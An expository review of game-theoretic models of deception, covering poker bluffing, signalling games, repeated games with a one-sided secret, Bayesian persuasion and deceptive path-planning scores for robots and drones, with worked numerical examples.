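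In 180 typical hands of equilibrium play, Player 1 has 90 black cards and bluffs on 30 of them. She wins 10 on the 10 bluffs that Player 2 passes on and loses 40 on the 20 that Player 2 meets. Her net loss is 30, the same as if she had folded all 30 hands, so these results alone show no gain from bluffing.

This comparison shows only that she can't improve her payoff by changing her own play. It can't show that the bluffs are useless, because the difference is zero in every equilibrium where she mixes between bluffing and honesty. If either did better against player 2's strategy, she wouldn't mix. The comparison is more informative when she doesn't mix. For example, when the chance of a winning card is 0.8 and player 2 always passes, each bluff turns a loss of 1 into a gain of 1.

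The comparison is most useful when the player would do better by being honest against the same opponent. Her strategy then isn't a best reply, so either she has made a mistake or she wants something the payoffs leave out, such as the satisfaction of fooling him.

### Honesty against an opponent who adapts

Suppose player 2 notices that she has stopped bluffing. He then passes whenever she raises, because she raises only with a red card. She wins 1 on each of her 90 red cards and loses 1 on each of her 90 black ones, so she breaks even over the 180 hands instead of winning 60, as she would have in equilibrium.

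A policy of bluffing a third of the time is worth 1/3 per hand, even though a single bluff is worth nothing if the opponent's strategy stays the same. Pan and colleagues find the same pattern in their allocation game, where a defender who always protects the real asset loses nothing until the attacker notices.

This comparison seems closest to what people want to know when they ask whether deception serves a player, since deceivers usually face opponents who learn. But it needs a definition of honesty, and there may be more than one. Player 1 could avoid misleading player 2 by raising only on red, or by folding every hand, which would keep all her cards secret. Both strategies earn 0, so secrecy alone is worth nothing to her in this game. She profits only when she raises on red and sometimes on black.

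The comparison also assumes that player 2 adapts completely. A real opponent might need hundreds of hands to notice that she had stopped bluffing, and until then she would keep winning 1/3 per hand.

### The card shown to both players

A third possibility is to turn the card face up before the betting. Player 2 then passes if she raises on red, and she folds on black because he would meet a raise. She wins 1 or loses 1 with equal probability, so her full-information value is 0. Her private information is worth 1/3 per hand. (Pan and colleagues express this kind of gain as a proportion of the full-information value, which is impossible here because that value is zero.)

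In the card game, the result is the same as for honesty with an opponent who adapts, because an honest player's actions reveal her card to player 2. In other games, private information can be valuable without any deception. Suppose a prize worth 1 is behind one of two doors, and two players choose doors simultaneously. If both choose the right door, they share the prize. When both know where it is, each gets 1/2. When only one knows, the other guesses and is right half the time, so the informed player expects 3/4. She gains 1/4, but she can't have misled her opponent, because he chose before he could see her do anything.

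Showing everyone the card therefore measures the whole advantage of knowing something the opponent doesn't, and deception may account for all or none of that advantage.

### The opponent's reply held fixed

Misleading an opponent can improve the deceiver's payoff only if his changed beliefs change what he does. One can check this by fixing his reply in advance, so that he can't act on what he infers. If a rule forces player 2 to meet exactly 2/3 of raises, player 1 expects 5/3 on red and −1 on black however often she bluffs. As she raises her bluffing probability *q* from 0 to 1, his belief in red after a raise falls from certainty to 1/2, but her average payoff stays at 1/3.

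A player might still profit from a misleading act when the reply is fixed, but that profit doesn't come from the deception. For example, a general may march along the coast because the road is faster, and mislead the enemy about her destination as a side effect. She would take the same road if the enemy's troops couldn't move. In the card game, if a rule forced player 2 to pass every time, each bluff would win the pot for player 1 whatever player 2 believed. The test's result therefore depends on which reply one fixes, and the equilibrium reply is the natural choice for judging equilibrium play.

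In the card game, removing the signal's influence looks much like honesty against an opponent whose strategy hasn't changed, because player 2 has only one decision to make. The two differ in the earlier game with strong and weak players. There, an opponent whose strategy hasn't changed still challenges less often after "strong", so the signal still influences him. Removing its influence means making him do the same thing after both signals. A weak player who then signals "strong" loses 1 by sending the signal and gains nothing from it.

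### The gain comes from the red cards

In equilibrium, player 1 loses an average of 1 on black, the same as if she were honest. On red she wins an average of 5/3 instead of 1. That extra 2/3 on half of her hands accounts for the whole gain of 1/3. Bluffing helps her because it makes player 2 pay to see her red cards, which he would never do if he could trust her raises.

The same reasoning works in any equilibrium where a weak type mixes between imitating a strong one and giving herself away, provided that an honest weak player would get the same treatment as one who gives herself away. Since the weak type mixes, both choices must pay her the same, and so she gets exactly what honesty would have given her. Any gain or loss from the deception then falls on the strong type she imitates:

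$$\text{average gain}=p(\text{strong})\times\left[U_{\text{equilibrium}}(\text{strong})-U_{\text{honest}}(\text{strong})\right]$$

Whether deception raises the informed player's average payoff therefore depends on whether the strong type benefits from being doubted. A player with a red card does, because she wants player 2 to meet her raise. Doubt hurts the strong player in the strong-and-weak game, because she wants her opponent to back off. If weak players never imitated her, he would always back off and she would get 2 instead of 1.5. The weak player gets 0 either way, so imitation lowers the informed player's average from 1 to 0.75, and she would be better off if she couldn't mislead him.

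Sobel describes a model by the economist Kristóf Madarász that falls between these two. A sender earns a fixed amount for making a favourable report, but pays a larger penalty if the report is false and the receiver audits it. In equilibrium, a sender with good news always reports it truthfully, and one with bad news sometimes lies. The receiver audits favourable reports when an audit is cheap enough. Audits don't penalize a truthful sender, so the receiver's doubt doesn't affect her payoff. The lies make the receiver's decisions worse and cost him money in audits, yet on average the sender earns no more than she would by always telling the truth.

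The strong type doesn't always receive the gain from deception. When the chance of a winning card is 0.8, player 1 raises with every losing card and player 2 always passes. Player 1 then wins 1 on a winning card, as she would with honest play, so the whole gain comes from the bluffs. The gain also comes entirely from bluffs in the card game if she commits to bluffing less than a third of the time.

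### What equilibrium guarantees in advance

A player in equilibrium is already making a best reply, so she can't do better by switching to honesty while her opponent's strategy stays the same. Comparing her payoffs from deception and honesty in this way can reveal a calculation error, but it isn't independent evidence that the deception is useful.

In a two-player zero-sum game, the equilibrium also guarantees that she does at least as well as she would by being honest against an opponent who adapts to her honesty. Her equilibrium strategy does at least as well as any other, including honesty, when the opponent replies as well as he can. She can't gain by showing him her card either, because he could always ignore it, so on average he would do at least as well as before and she would do no better. In zero-sum games, then, the only open questions are whether the gain is greater than zero and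 how large it is. In other games, a player can make a best reply at every point and still be worse off for being able to deceive, as the strong-and-weak game shows.

Testing is also difficult when a game has several equilibria with different payoffs. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 3*, uses an example that In-Koo Cho and David Kreps published in 1987. Player 1 is "surly" with probability 9/10 and a "wimp" with probability 1/10. She chooses beer or quiche for breakfast, and player 2 sees her choice and then decides whether to challenge her to a duel. He wants to fight a wimp but not a surly player. In the usual version, she gets 1 for eating the breakfast she prefers (beer if she is surly, quiche if she is a wimp) and 2 for avoiding a duel.

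The game has two pooling equilibria. In one, both types of player 1 drink beer, and player 2 would fight anyone who ate quiche. In the other, both types eat quiche, and player 2 would fight anyone who drank beer. Player 2 never fights in either equilibrium, because both types have the same breakfast and player 1 is probably surly.

| | Surly player gets | Wimp gets | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 2 knows the type | 3 | 1 | 2.8 |
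| Both drink beer | 3 | 2 | 2.9 |
| Both eat quiche | 2 | 3 | 2.1 |

Compared with a game in which player 2 knows her type, player 1's private information raises her average payoff by 0.1 if both types drink beer and lowers it by 0.7 if both eat quiche. The payoffs and the prior are the same in both cases, so one can't say whether hiding her type benefits her without knowing which equilibrium the players are in. The two types' interests also conflict, which can't be seen from the averages. A wimp does better in both equilibria than she would if player 2 knew her type, and she does best when both types eat quiche, where the average payoff is lowest.

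Cho and Kreps's intuitive criterion is one attempt to rule out less plausible equilibria. If the opponent sees a signal that nobody sends in equilibrium, he should give no probability to any type who would do worse by sending it than in equilibrium, even if he gave the reasonable reply that type would like best. A wimp gets 3 when everyone eats quiche and could get at most 2 by drinking beer. Player 2 should therefore conclude that anyone who drinks beer is surly, and he shouldn't fight her. Surly players would then switch to beer, so the quiche equilibrium fails.

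The criterion relies on an imagined speech in which player 1 explains why only a surly player would have ordered beer. Wolitzky notes the objection, which he calls the "Stiglitz critique", that if players can make such speeches, the speeches ought to be part of the game. He also reaches the same result without speeches. Suppose player 2 has to pay a small amount to find out what player 1 had for breakfast. If nobody ever drinks beer, he won't pay to check for it, so his threat to fight beer drinkers no longer deters anyone, and surly players drink beer. Wimps can't copy them every time, because then player 2 would have no reason to watch and a wimp could safely eat quiche. If the cost of watching is low enough, wimps eat quiche just often enough to give player 2 a reason to watch, and as that cost approaches zero, wimps almost always drink beer.

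In real games, it may not be clear what the opponent knows. Ferguson and Ferguson think it would be remarkable if two poker players put the same probability on a winning card after several rounds of betting, and player 2 learns something from his own hidden card that player 1 doesn't know. Player 1 may also give herself away by hesitating or looking nervous. Suppose she bluffs on exactly a third of her black cards, but player 2 can always tell when she is bluffing. He passes when she bets on a red card and meets her bet when she bluffs on a black one. She then wins 1 on red and loses an average of 4/3 on black, so she loses an average of 1/6 per hand with a rate of bluffing that should have earned her 1/3.

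## When should an informed player conceal, mislead or reveal?

The poker players in the last section settled each hand with a single raise. If two players meet repeatedly and the secret stays the same, the opponent can learn from how the informed player uses it in one round and apply that in later rounds. In the 1960s, the game theorists Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler worked out how much of her information the informed player should use. Depending on the game, she should hide all of it, reveal all of it, or mislead her opponent at one particular rate.

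### The repeated game

Renault (2018), in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, sets out the standard model. Chance picks one of two states, L or R, and only the informed player learns which. The state determines the payoff table used at every stage. At each stage, the informed player chooses a row while her opponent chooses a column. Both then see the row and the column, but the opponent doesn't see the payoff, which might reveal the state. The game is zero-sum, and the players care about their average payoff over a very long run.

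For example, a smuggler tries to cross a border every night by one of two roads, and a guard can watch only one. Only one road goes through, and the smuggler knows which. She earns 1 if she takes the road that goes through while the guard watches the other, and 0 otherwise. In the tables below, L means that the left road goes through. The rows show whether she takes the left or right road. The guard watches the right road in the first column and the left road in the second.

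$$L=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad R=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The guard starts out believing that the two states are equally likely. Each morning he finds out which road she took, but not whether she got through.

If she were crossing only once, she should take the good road. The guard would have to guess, so she would have an even chance of getting through. If she did this every night, though, he would know from the second night which road to watch and would always stop her, so her long-run average would be 0. She could instead ignore what she knows and toss a coin every night. She would then waste half her nights on the bad road and meet the guard on half of the others, for an average of 1/4, which she could keep up indefinitely.

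Gilpin and Sandholm (2008) describe this choice as a trade-off between a short-term gain and a long-term informed advantage. The length of the game therefore matters. If the smuggler knows that she will cross exactly *T* times, she can choose her road by coin toss until the last night and then take the good road. This guarantees her an average of 1/4 + 1/(4*T*), or 0.275 for ten crossings. Renault shows that adding stages never raises the average that the informed player can guarantee.

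### The value of ignoring what one knows

Write *p* for the probability that the opponent gives to L. If the informed player plays the same way in both states, she in effect faces a single table, the average of L and R weighted by *p*. The function *u(p)* is the value of that averaged game, meaning the most she can guarantee herself in it:

$$u(p)=\max_x\,\min_y\,\sum_{i,j}x_i\,y_j\,\big[p\,L_{ij}+(1-p)\,R_{ij}\big]$$

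Here *x* and *y* are the two players' mixed strategies. In the smuggling game, the averaged table has *p* at the top left, 1 − *p* at the bottom right, and zeros elsewhere. If the smuggler takes the left road with probability 1 − *p*, her expected payoff is *p*(1 − *p*) whichever road the guard watches, and she can't guarantee more. So *u(p)* = *p*(1 − *p*), which is 1/4 when *p* = 1/2.

She can also reveal some of her information first and then ignore the rest. Aumann and Maschler proved that the best long-run average she can guarantee is cav *u(p)*, where cav *u* is the smallest concave function that is nowhere below *u*. Its graph is like a string stretched tight over the graph of *u*, lying along the hills and running straight across the valleys.

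She can reach the string by splitting the opponent's belief. A point on a straight stretch lies between two points where the string touches the graph, at beliefs *p*₁ and *p*₂. She wants him to end up at *p*₁ with probability λ₁ and at *p*₂ with probability λ₂, and she can arrange this whenever the two beliefs average out to *p*. She sends signal *s* with probability

$$\frac{\lambda_s\,p_s}{p}\ \text{ in state L}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{\lambda_s\,(1-p_s)}{1-p}\ \text{ in state R}$$

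He then uses Bayes' rule to update his belief to *p*₁ or *p*₂. Her signal can be the row she plays at the first stage, because one stage makes no difference to a long-run average. After that she ignores her information and earns *u*(*p*₁) or *u*(*p*₂), depending on his belief, so her expected average is λ₁*u*(*p*₁) + λ₂*u*(*p*₂), the height of the string at *p*.

She can't do better because using her secret changes the opponent's belief, and his belief can't keep changing by much. The more her choice of row depends on the state, the further his belief moves on average, and Renault shows that suitable measures of the two are equal. The squares of all the changes in his belief have an expected sum of at most *p*(1 − *p*), which is 1/4 at even odds. So on average his belief changes by 0.1 or more at no more than 25 stages, however long the game lasts. At nearly all the other stages she plays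 almost as if she knew nothing, and if he replies well to his current belief *q*, she earns little more than *u(q)*.

The same argument limits what she can earn in a game of *T* stages. With two states, and *M* for the largest payoff in either table (ignoring signs), her value *v*<sub>*T*</sub>(*p*) satisfies

$$\text{cav}\,u(p)\ \le\ v_T(p)\ \le\ \text{cav}\,u(p)+\frac{2M\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{\sqrt{T}}$$

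For the smuggler at even odds, the last term is 1/√*T*, so after 10,000 nights her secret can have added at most 0.01 to the average payoff of 1/4 that she gets by tossing coins.

The theorem assumes that only one player has a secret. When both do, the game may have no long-run value. Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir found an example in which one player can guarantee herself a payoff of no more than −1/4, while the other can't be sure of holding her below 0.

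### Three games at even odds

In the smuggling game, *u* is already concave, so no signal can raise the smuggler's expected payoff and she should conceal everything. A signal that made the guard 3/4 sure of the state would lower her expected payoff from 1/4 to 3/16. Her silence doesn't deceive him in Sobel's sense, because he would believe the same thing whichever road she took.

Reversing the sign of the payoff reverses the advice. Suppose both roads now go through, but one has a spot where the guard could ambush her, and only she knows which road it is. She loses 1 if she takes that road while he is waiting on it, and nothing otherwise. The tables are as before with −1 in place of 1, and *u(p)* = −*p*(1 − *p*). If she tosses a coin, she loses an average of 1/4. If she takes the safe road every night, she loses nothing. The guard soon works out where the ambush spot is, but he can't use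 the knowledge because she never takes that road. No outcome gives her more than 0, so she couldn't do better by misleading him.

The third game has three columns:

$$L=\begin{pmatrix}4&0&2\\4&0&-2\end{pmatrix}\qquad R=\begin{pmatrix}0&4&-2\\0&4&2\end{pmatrix}$$

The opponent loses 4 in L and nothing in R if he chooses the first column, and the reverse if he chooses the second. Her row matters only if he chooses the third column, which is in effect a bet that she isn't using her information. He then loses 2 to her if her row fits the state (top in L, bottom in R) and wins 2 from her if it doesn't.

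If she reveals the state, he chooses the column where he loses nothing, and she earns 0. If she ignores the state, her row fits it only half the time, so he breaks even in the third column and she again earns 0.

She does better with a signal that is usually right. At the start, she picks the row that fits the state with probability 3/4 and the other row with probability 1/4, then plays that row in every round. When the opponent sees top, he gives L a probability of 3/4. His average loss is then 3 in the first column, 4 × 1/4 = 1 in the second, and 2 × 3/4 − 2 × 1/4 = 1 in the third. She averages at least 1 whatever he does.

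More generally, let *r* be the probability that she picks the row that doesn't fit. If she rarely misleads him, he trusts her row and chooses the column where he probably loses nothing, and he loses 4*r* on average. If she misleads him often, he bets that her row is misleading and chooses the third column, where he loses 2 − 4*r* on average. He chooses the column with the smaller average loss, so her payoff rises until *r* = 1/4 and then falls. The table compares the three games when she sends such a signal and ignores the rest of her information from then on.

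| How often the signal points to the wrong state | Smuggling | Ambush | Three columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never (reveals everything) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/8 | 0.11 | −0.11 | 1/2 |
| 1/4 | 0.19 | −0.19 | 1 |
| 3/8 | 0.23 | −0.23 | 1/2 |
| 1/2 (reveals nothing) | 1/4 | −1/4 | 0 |

In the third game, the informed player deliberately misleads her opponent and profits from the policy. When the state is L and she plays bottom, his probability for L falls from 1/2 to 1/4. But a misleading row doesn't have to earn her more than a truthful one. Suppose he responds to top by playing the second and third columns with equal probability, and to bottom by playing the first and third with equal probability. In L, top then earns her 0 or 2 and bottom earns her 4 or −2, so both average 1. As with bluffing in poker, she gains by mixing the two rows.

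Playing bottom in L until he was convinced and then switching to top would earn her an average of 3 if he didn't react, but he sees every row she plays. Renault describes a strategy, based on a theorem by David Blackwell, that lets the opponent hold her long-run average to 1 in both states without knowing the state or her strategy.

### When the shape of *u* gives misleading a purpose

In all three games, the informed player would earn 0 if the opponent also knew the state. On the graph, this full-information value is the height of the straight line from *u*(0) to *u*(1). If neither player knew the state, she would earn *u*, which is 1/4 in the smuggling game, −1/4 in the ambush game and 0 in the three-column game. When only she knows the state, her best long-run averages in these games are 1/4, 0 and 1, respectively. The smuggler therefore gains 1/4 from the guard's ignorance and nothing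 from her own knowledge. In the ambush game, her knowledge adds 1/4 and the opponent's ignorance adds nothing. In the three-column game, she needs both her knowledge and the opponent's ignorance to earn 1 instead of 0.

With two states, this gives a test for whether misleading has a purpose. If, at the prior, the string is as high as *u*, she can do as well by staying silent. If it is as high as the straight line, she can do as well by telling the opponent everything. If it is higher than both, she can reach it only with informative signals, at least one of which leaves him unsure. She sends that signal in both states, and in one of them her other signal would have brought him nearer the truth, so reaching the string requires her to mislead him sometimes.

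The answer also depends on his initial belief. In the three-column game, *u* peaks at 1 when *p* = 1/4 and *p* = 3/4, and dips between them. If he begins at *p* = 0.6, silence earns her only 0.4, while the best signal still earns her 1. She now misleads him in 1/8 of cases when the state is L and 7/16 of cases when it is R, because he already leans towards L and takes less persuading. If he begins at *p* = 0.9, she is on the outer slope of a peak, where the string and the graph coincide. She should then stay silent and earn 0.4, since any further information would lower her average payoff or leave it unchanged.

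### Is the prosecutor deceiving the judge?

Kamenica and Gentzkow use the same string to solve the prosecutor's problem. His payoff is 0 when the probability the judge assigns to guilt is below 0.5, and 1 when it is 0.5 or more. A string stretched over the graph of this payoff rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 as her belief goes from 0 to 0.5. At the prior of 0.3 its height is 0.6, the 60% conviction rate from before. An investigation that always found the truth would lead to a conviction in only 30% of cases.

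The prosecutor designs an investigation that never clears a guilty defendant, because clearing one would lose him a conviction without any benefit. He also makes the evidence of guilt only as strong as the judge needs to convict. If it were stronger, he could have the investigation implicate more innocent defendants, and the judge would still convict everyone it implicated.

Kamenica and Gentzkow call Aumann and Maschler's problem mathematically analogous to theirs, because early moves in an endless game don't affect overall payoffs and so serve only as signals. But the guard wants the smuggler to fail, while the judge only wants the right verdict. The prosecutor's investigation leads her to convict all the guilty and an equal number of innocent people, which doubles his conviction rate compared with full disclosure. She gains nothing from the evidence, because she is right in 70% of cases,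 the same as if she acquitted everyone.

It is harder to say whether the prosecutor deceives the judge. When the investigation wrongly points to guilt, the result moves her away from the truth. The signals have the same structure as those of the strong and weak players, where Sobel counts the weak player's imitation as deceptive. But his test depends on whether the sender could have sent something else. Once the result is in, the law leaves the prosecutor no choice about what to report, and when he picked the investigation he knew no more than the judge. He could choose only how much they would both learn. Sobel calls a message "persuasive" if it makes the receiver act differently from how he would have acted on his prior information.

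*Communication with endogenous deception costs* (Eilat and Neeman, 2023) uses a different benchmark. In its model, a sender deceives the receiver when she departs from the strategy he expects and thereby gives him a belief he shouldn't have. A prosecutor would deceive the judge only by falsifying a result. If he reports every result faithfully, he deceives nobody, even when a particular result is misleading.

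In their example, the receiver initially puts probability 1/3 on the state in which the sender's preferred action is also best for him, and he takes that action if the probability reaches 1/2. If deceiving him doesn't lower her payoff, he can't trust any message, and she gets 0. If it lowers her payoff by the size of the resulting error in his belief, she can sustain an equilibrium in which she reveals the state, which earns her 1/3. If the reduction is infinite, she can commit to any strategy and gets 2/3, so she does best when she can't deceive him, as they define deception.

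This definition suits the courtroom, where nobody who knows the truth chooses to hide it, but it fits the three-column game less well. In that game, a player who knows the state is L sometimes plays bottom because of what her opponent will infer. It seems strained to say she isn't deceiving him just because he knows she does this a quarter of the time.

The prosecutor's commitment is realistic in some settings. Kamenica and Gentzkow cite *Brady v. Maryland*, in which the US Supreme Court required prosecutors to disclose material evidence favourable to the accused. They also mention drug trials, whose sponsors must submit the design in advance. They show that a sender who cannot commit can never earn more than one who can, whatever form the communication takes.

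*Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) considers a sender who can choose whether to disclose the outcome of an experiment. The receiver allows for this selective disclosure, and can still end up with the same beliefs as under full commitment, though often through a quite different experiment. This requires that silence lead to the action the sender likes least, as when a prosecutor presents no evidence and the judge acquits.

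### Using a secret gradually

Aumann and Maschler's players are infinitely patient, and they see each other's actions perfectly. Anderson and Smith (2013), in *Dynamic Deception*, drop both assumptions. In their wartime example, an attacker prepares to invade at one of two sites, A or B, whenever the weather allows, which neither side can predict. The terrain at one site suits her forces better, and only she knows which. She can put up to *M* units of resources per unit of time into either site. Her payoff accrues at the rate

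$$\Delta\,(1-2\pi\pm\xi)$$

where Δ is her effort at A minus her effort at B, π is the share of the defence at A, and ξ is the advantage of the better terrain, added if A is the better site and subtracted if B is. She mainly wants to be where the defender isn't. He sees Δ only through random noise of variance σ².

If he could see her preparations clearly, her secret would be worth nothing. He can always divide his forces so that an attacker who ignores the terrain expects a payoff of 0, so *u* is zero at every belief and the string is flat. When noise obscures her preparations, she can use the secret without revealing all of it at once, and she has a reason to do so because she is impatient.

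Her best strategy depends on a single number, which Anderson and Smith call the deception parameter:

$$\psi=\frac{r\sigma^2}{M^2}$$

Here *r* measures impatience, including the chance that the game will soon end. If the invasion is likely to come soon or the defender can barely see her preparations, ψ is large and the informed player should exploit her information. She should hide more of that information if she has a long wait or he sees well. Greater resources also lower ψ, because larger preparations are easier to detect.

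When ψ is at least 1, she acts as though the game had only one stage. If the defender thinks the wrong site more likely, she puts everything into the right one. As he becomes surer of the truth, she divides her effort more evenly, and when he is 80% sure, the right site gets an advantage of only *M*/4. When ψ is below 1, there is also a middle range of beliefs, the "confounding region", in which she holds back whichever site is better. This range widens as ψ falls.

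In all of these cases, she puts no more into the wrong site than the right one, and on average the defender's belief moves towards the truth. She deceives him by weakening the evidence so that noise can hide it for longer. In another version of the model, where Δ reflects the probabilities of two actions, she does sometimes choose the wrong action. The defender leans further towards the site he thinks more likely than he would against an attacker who knew no more than he did, at least when his belief is strong enough to lie outside the confounding region.

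The secret loses nearly all its value long before it is fully revealed. Anderson and Smith find that the expected time until the opponent learns the whole truth is infinite, but that an informed player with no limit on resources, starting from even odds, collects 99% of the secret's value in a little over 1.5/*r* years, where *r* is the interest rate. At 10%, that is about 15 years. They compare this with real frauds, such as Charles Ponzi's, which lasted two years, and Bernie Madoff's, which lasted about 15. The comparison is loose, because the 15-year figure assumes no risk of sudden exposure.

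The defender can shorten the process by spying. In simple decision problems, a very small amount of noisy information is worth almost nothing, so people should buy a lot of it or none. In this game, a little spying can be worthwhile, because an attacker who faces a better-informed defender exploits her secret less, which makes each further piece of intelligence less valuable than the one before. This effect occurs only when ψ is below about 8.16 and the defender is reasonably unsure. Using war as an example, Anderson and Smith expect small-scale spying in long conflicts, where *r* is low, but not in wars where tight limits on resources make ψ large.

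Averaged over the two states, the attacker always prefers more noise. But if the defender is already nearly right, more noise can hurt her because it makes him lean even more heavily towards the likelier site, which is the one she wants to attack.

Anderson and Smith also let the attacker pay for noise, for example with camouflage or with fake radio traffic like the Allies' before D-Day. The defender can tell how noisy his observations are, so she has to buy the same amount whichever site is better. Otherwise, the amount of noise would reveal the site. If her resources are large enough, she buys the most noise when he thinks the two sites are equally likely. She stops when a little more noise would cost more than the future payoff it protects.

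## What happens when misleading the observer becomes the goal?

In Anderson and Smith's invasion model, the attacker hides her plans only as far as hiding improves her payoff. Instead, engineers who plan routes for robots and drones often score each route by how wrong or unsure it would leave an observer about the destination. A computer then finds the best-scoring route that still ends in the right place. This deception score is a surrogate for the designer's real goal, which might be to get a delivery drone past people who would attack it if they knew where it was going.

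### Scores for misleading routes

Every score of this kind needs a model of what the observer believes. Savas, Verginis and Topcu (2021), in *Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, assume that he expects the agent to head for its goal fairly efficiently, so he looks at how much closer to each goal it has come. In a simple version that Rostobaya and colleagues use for comparison with their own game, his probability for goal *g*, once the agent has moved from *s*₀ to *s*, is proportional to

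$$b_0(g)\,e^{\,d(s_0,g)-d(s,g)}$$

where *b*₀ is the prior and *d* is the shortest distance. Suppose two goals are equally likely at first, and three steps bring the agent 3 units closer to one and 1 unit closer to the other. The odds are then *e*² to 1, and the observer puts 88% on the first goal.

A planner that exaggerates sends the agent towards a decoy. With two possible goals, it picks the route that minimises the observer's probability for the true one, added up over every step *t*:

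$$\sum_t P_t(\text{true})$$

A planner that aims for ambiguity tries to keep the goals equally likely for as long as possible. It minimises

$$\sum_t \big|P_t(\text{true})-P_t(\text{decoy})\big|$$

When there are more than two goals, Savas and colleagues calculate the exaggeration score by comparing the true goal with the most likely decoy, and the ambiguity score by comparing every pair of goals.

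Chen, Savas and colleagues (2022), in *Deceptive Planning for Resource Allocation*, score a whole team, such as a swarm of drones that will divide itself among several sites. The observer knows a few divisions that the team might be planning, and for each one he expects a certain mix of routes. The score uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

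$$\text{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Let Γ be the mix of routes the team really follows, Γ<sub>true</sub> the mix the observer expects from the true plan, and Γ<sub>*i*</sub> the mix he expects from plan *i*. To exaggerate, the team maximises

$$\max_i\big[\text{KL}(\Gamma\,\|\,\Gamma_{\text{true}})-\text{KL}(\Gamma\,\|\,\Gamma_i)\big]$$

This equals the average logarithm of how many times as probable the team's routes are under the best decoy plan as under the true plan. A route that is four times as probable under the decoy plan adds log 4, weighted by how often the team uses it. To be ambiguous, the team instead minimises its largest divergence from any of the plans.

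Routes chosen using these scores do mislead people. Savas and colleagues showed 320 people part of a route on a grid and asked them to guess which of two goals it led to. Exaggerated routes from their planner produced wrong guesses ten times as often as the shortest route did, and twice as often as routes from an earlier method that improves a path by small local changes. Chen and colleagues also tested 320 people, and scored their answers by correctness and confidence. Exaggerated and ambiguous routes both fooled people more than undisguised ones, and exaggerated routes fooled them most. Telling people in advance about the deception made no consistent difference. But participants in these experiments couldn't act on their guesses, so the results don't show whether the agent would have gained from misleading them.

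### What the scores assume

The agent has to know how the observer reasons, and that reasoning has to stay the same. Savas and colleagues assume that the agent knows how the observer measures the cost of a route and how much efficiency the observer expects. The result can depend heavily on these settings. If the observer expects the agent to wander almost at random, no route can mislead the observer, and their planner returns the shortest one.

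An observer who follows the assumed rule also never allows for deception. Suppose there are two goals and every agent heads for the wrong one first. Anyone who knows this can work out the true goal from the first few steps, much as he could work out a player's strength if every player lied about being strong or weak. An observer who learns over repeated encounters, as in *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (2026), might learn this pattern. People may not follow the assumed rule in the first place. Chen and colleagues' participants tended to favour goals near the starting point, even when the researchers flipped the map.

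The scores also ignore what the observer does. Lowering the probability he assigns to the true goal from 0.4 to 0.1 improves an exaggeration score even if this doesn't change what he does. The score therefore can't determine how much deception is worthwhile, so the designer has to decide. Savas and colleagues use a discount factor to control how acceptable longer detours are, and they can add a deadline. In a test on a map of Manhattan, they required an 80% chance of arriving on time. With 30 minutes allowed, the agent took a shortest route. With 40 minutes, it went towards the decoy first, though the calculation doesn't show whether the detour was worthwhile.

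Newer planners still work this way. In *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner*, Fang, Sadler and Blum (2026) model a passive observer who expects optimal paths. Their agents plan a few steps at a time and choose at random among short routes, favouring those with a low weighted sum of costs. One weight controls deception and another controls progress towards the goal, and the user can change both while the agents are moving.

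There are practical reasons to use such scores. Savas and colleagues' method only requires solving linear programs, which computers can do quickly, and it works with many goals and uncertain travel times. They point out that game-theoretic strategies are generally restricted to small problems because equilibria in dynamic games are hard to compute. A designer may also have no idea how the observer will act on his beliefs. A score based on those beliefs may then be the best available, though it is still a guess about what helps the deceiver.

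### Scoring a belief by what the observer does with it

Suttle, Milzman and colleagues (2025), in *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions*, give the observer something to do. He can interfere once, for example by placing an obstacle at one of several points, and he picks whichever intervention he expects to cost the agent most. Write *J<sub>i</sub>*(*g*) for the agent's cost of reaching goal *g* after intervention *i*. An observer with beliefs *b* chooses

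$$i^*(b)=\arg\max_i\sum_g b(g)\,J_i(g)$$

Suppose the observer can close one of two bridges to delay the agent, who is going to goal A. Closing the north bridge adds 10 minutes only to the journey to A, and closing the south bridge adds 6 minutes only to the journey to goal B. If *p* is the observer's probability that the agent is going to A, he closes the north bridge when 10*p* is greater than 6(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above 3/8. The agent therefore saves 10 minutes by lowering *p* from above 3/8 to just below it, and lowering it further saves no more time.

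Suttle and colleagues use two scores. One is the agent's own cost after the intervention that the observer's belief leads to, *J*<sub>*i*\*</sub>(true goal). In the bridge example, this score treats all beliefs below 3/8 as equally good. The other is the highest cost that the observer expects he can impose. The added part of that cost is lowest when *p* is exactly 3/8, where he can't tell which bridge is better to close. This is ambiguity about his decision rather than the destination, so the two goals needn't look equally likely.

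The difference shows up in a grid with several goals, where the observer can affect the cost of reaching only the top two. Under Savas and colleagues' exaggeration score, the agent makes detours towards the other goals, as it does under their ambiguity score at one setting of the discount factor. These detours lengthen the route without changing what the observer does. Suttle and colleagues' scores leave out the goals whose cost the observer can't affect.

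The newer scores also tended to produce lower-cost routes when the observer intervened during the "critical deception window". This is the period when small changes in the agent's position have a large effect on the observer's belief, and the observer's choice has a large effect on the agent's costs. The window ran from step 1 to step 5 in the first grid and from step 19 to step 30 in the second. However, the older scores did better outside the window in the first grid, and the older ambiguity score did better after step 26 in the second.

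This is a step towards purposeful deception, because a false belief now matters only through the action it produces. However, the observer still interprets the route by the same fixed rule and doesn't consider that the agent may have chosen the route to influence his intervention. A designer also still has to set the discount factor.

### A game with a hidden destination

Rostobaya and colleagues remove the fixed rule by letting both sides choose their strategies. In their zero-sum game, an attacker travels to one of two goals, A or B, and a defender watches her without knowing which. Each time she covers a road of length *w*, he receives *w* units of resources. After seeing which road she took, he permanently assigns those units to one of the goals. Her cost is the amount he has placed at her true goal by the time she arrives. If he knew her goal, he would put everything there and she would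 take the shortest route, so her full-information cost is the shortest distance to her goal.

Let A be the goal with the higher prior. In equilibrium, the defender keeps track of *c<sub>t</sub>*, the closest she has come to A so far. After a move of length *w*, he protects A with probability

$$\frac{c_{t-1}-c_t}{w}$$

and protects B otherwise. On a grid where every step has length 1, this means that he protects A whenever she gets closer to it than ever before, and B the rest of the time.

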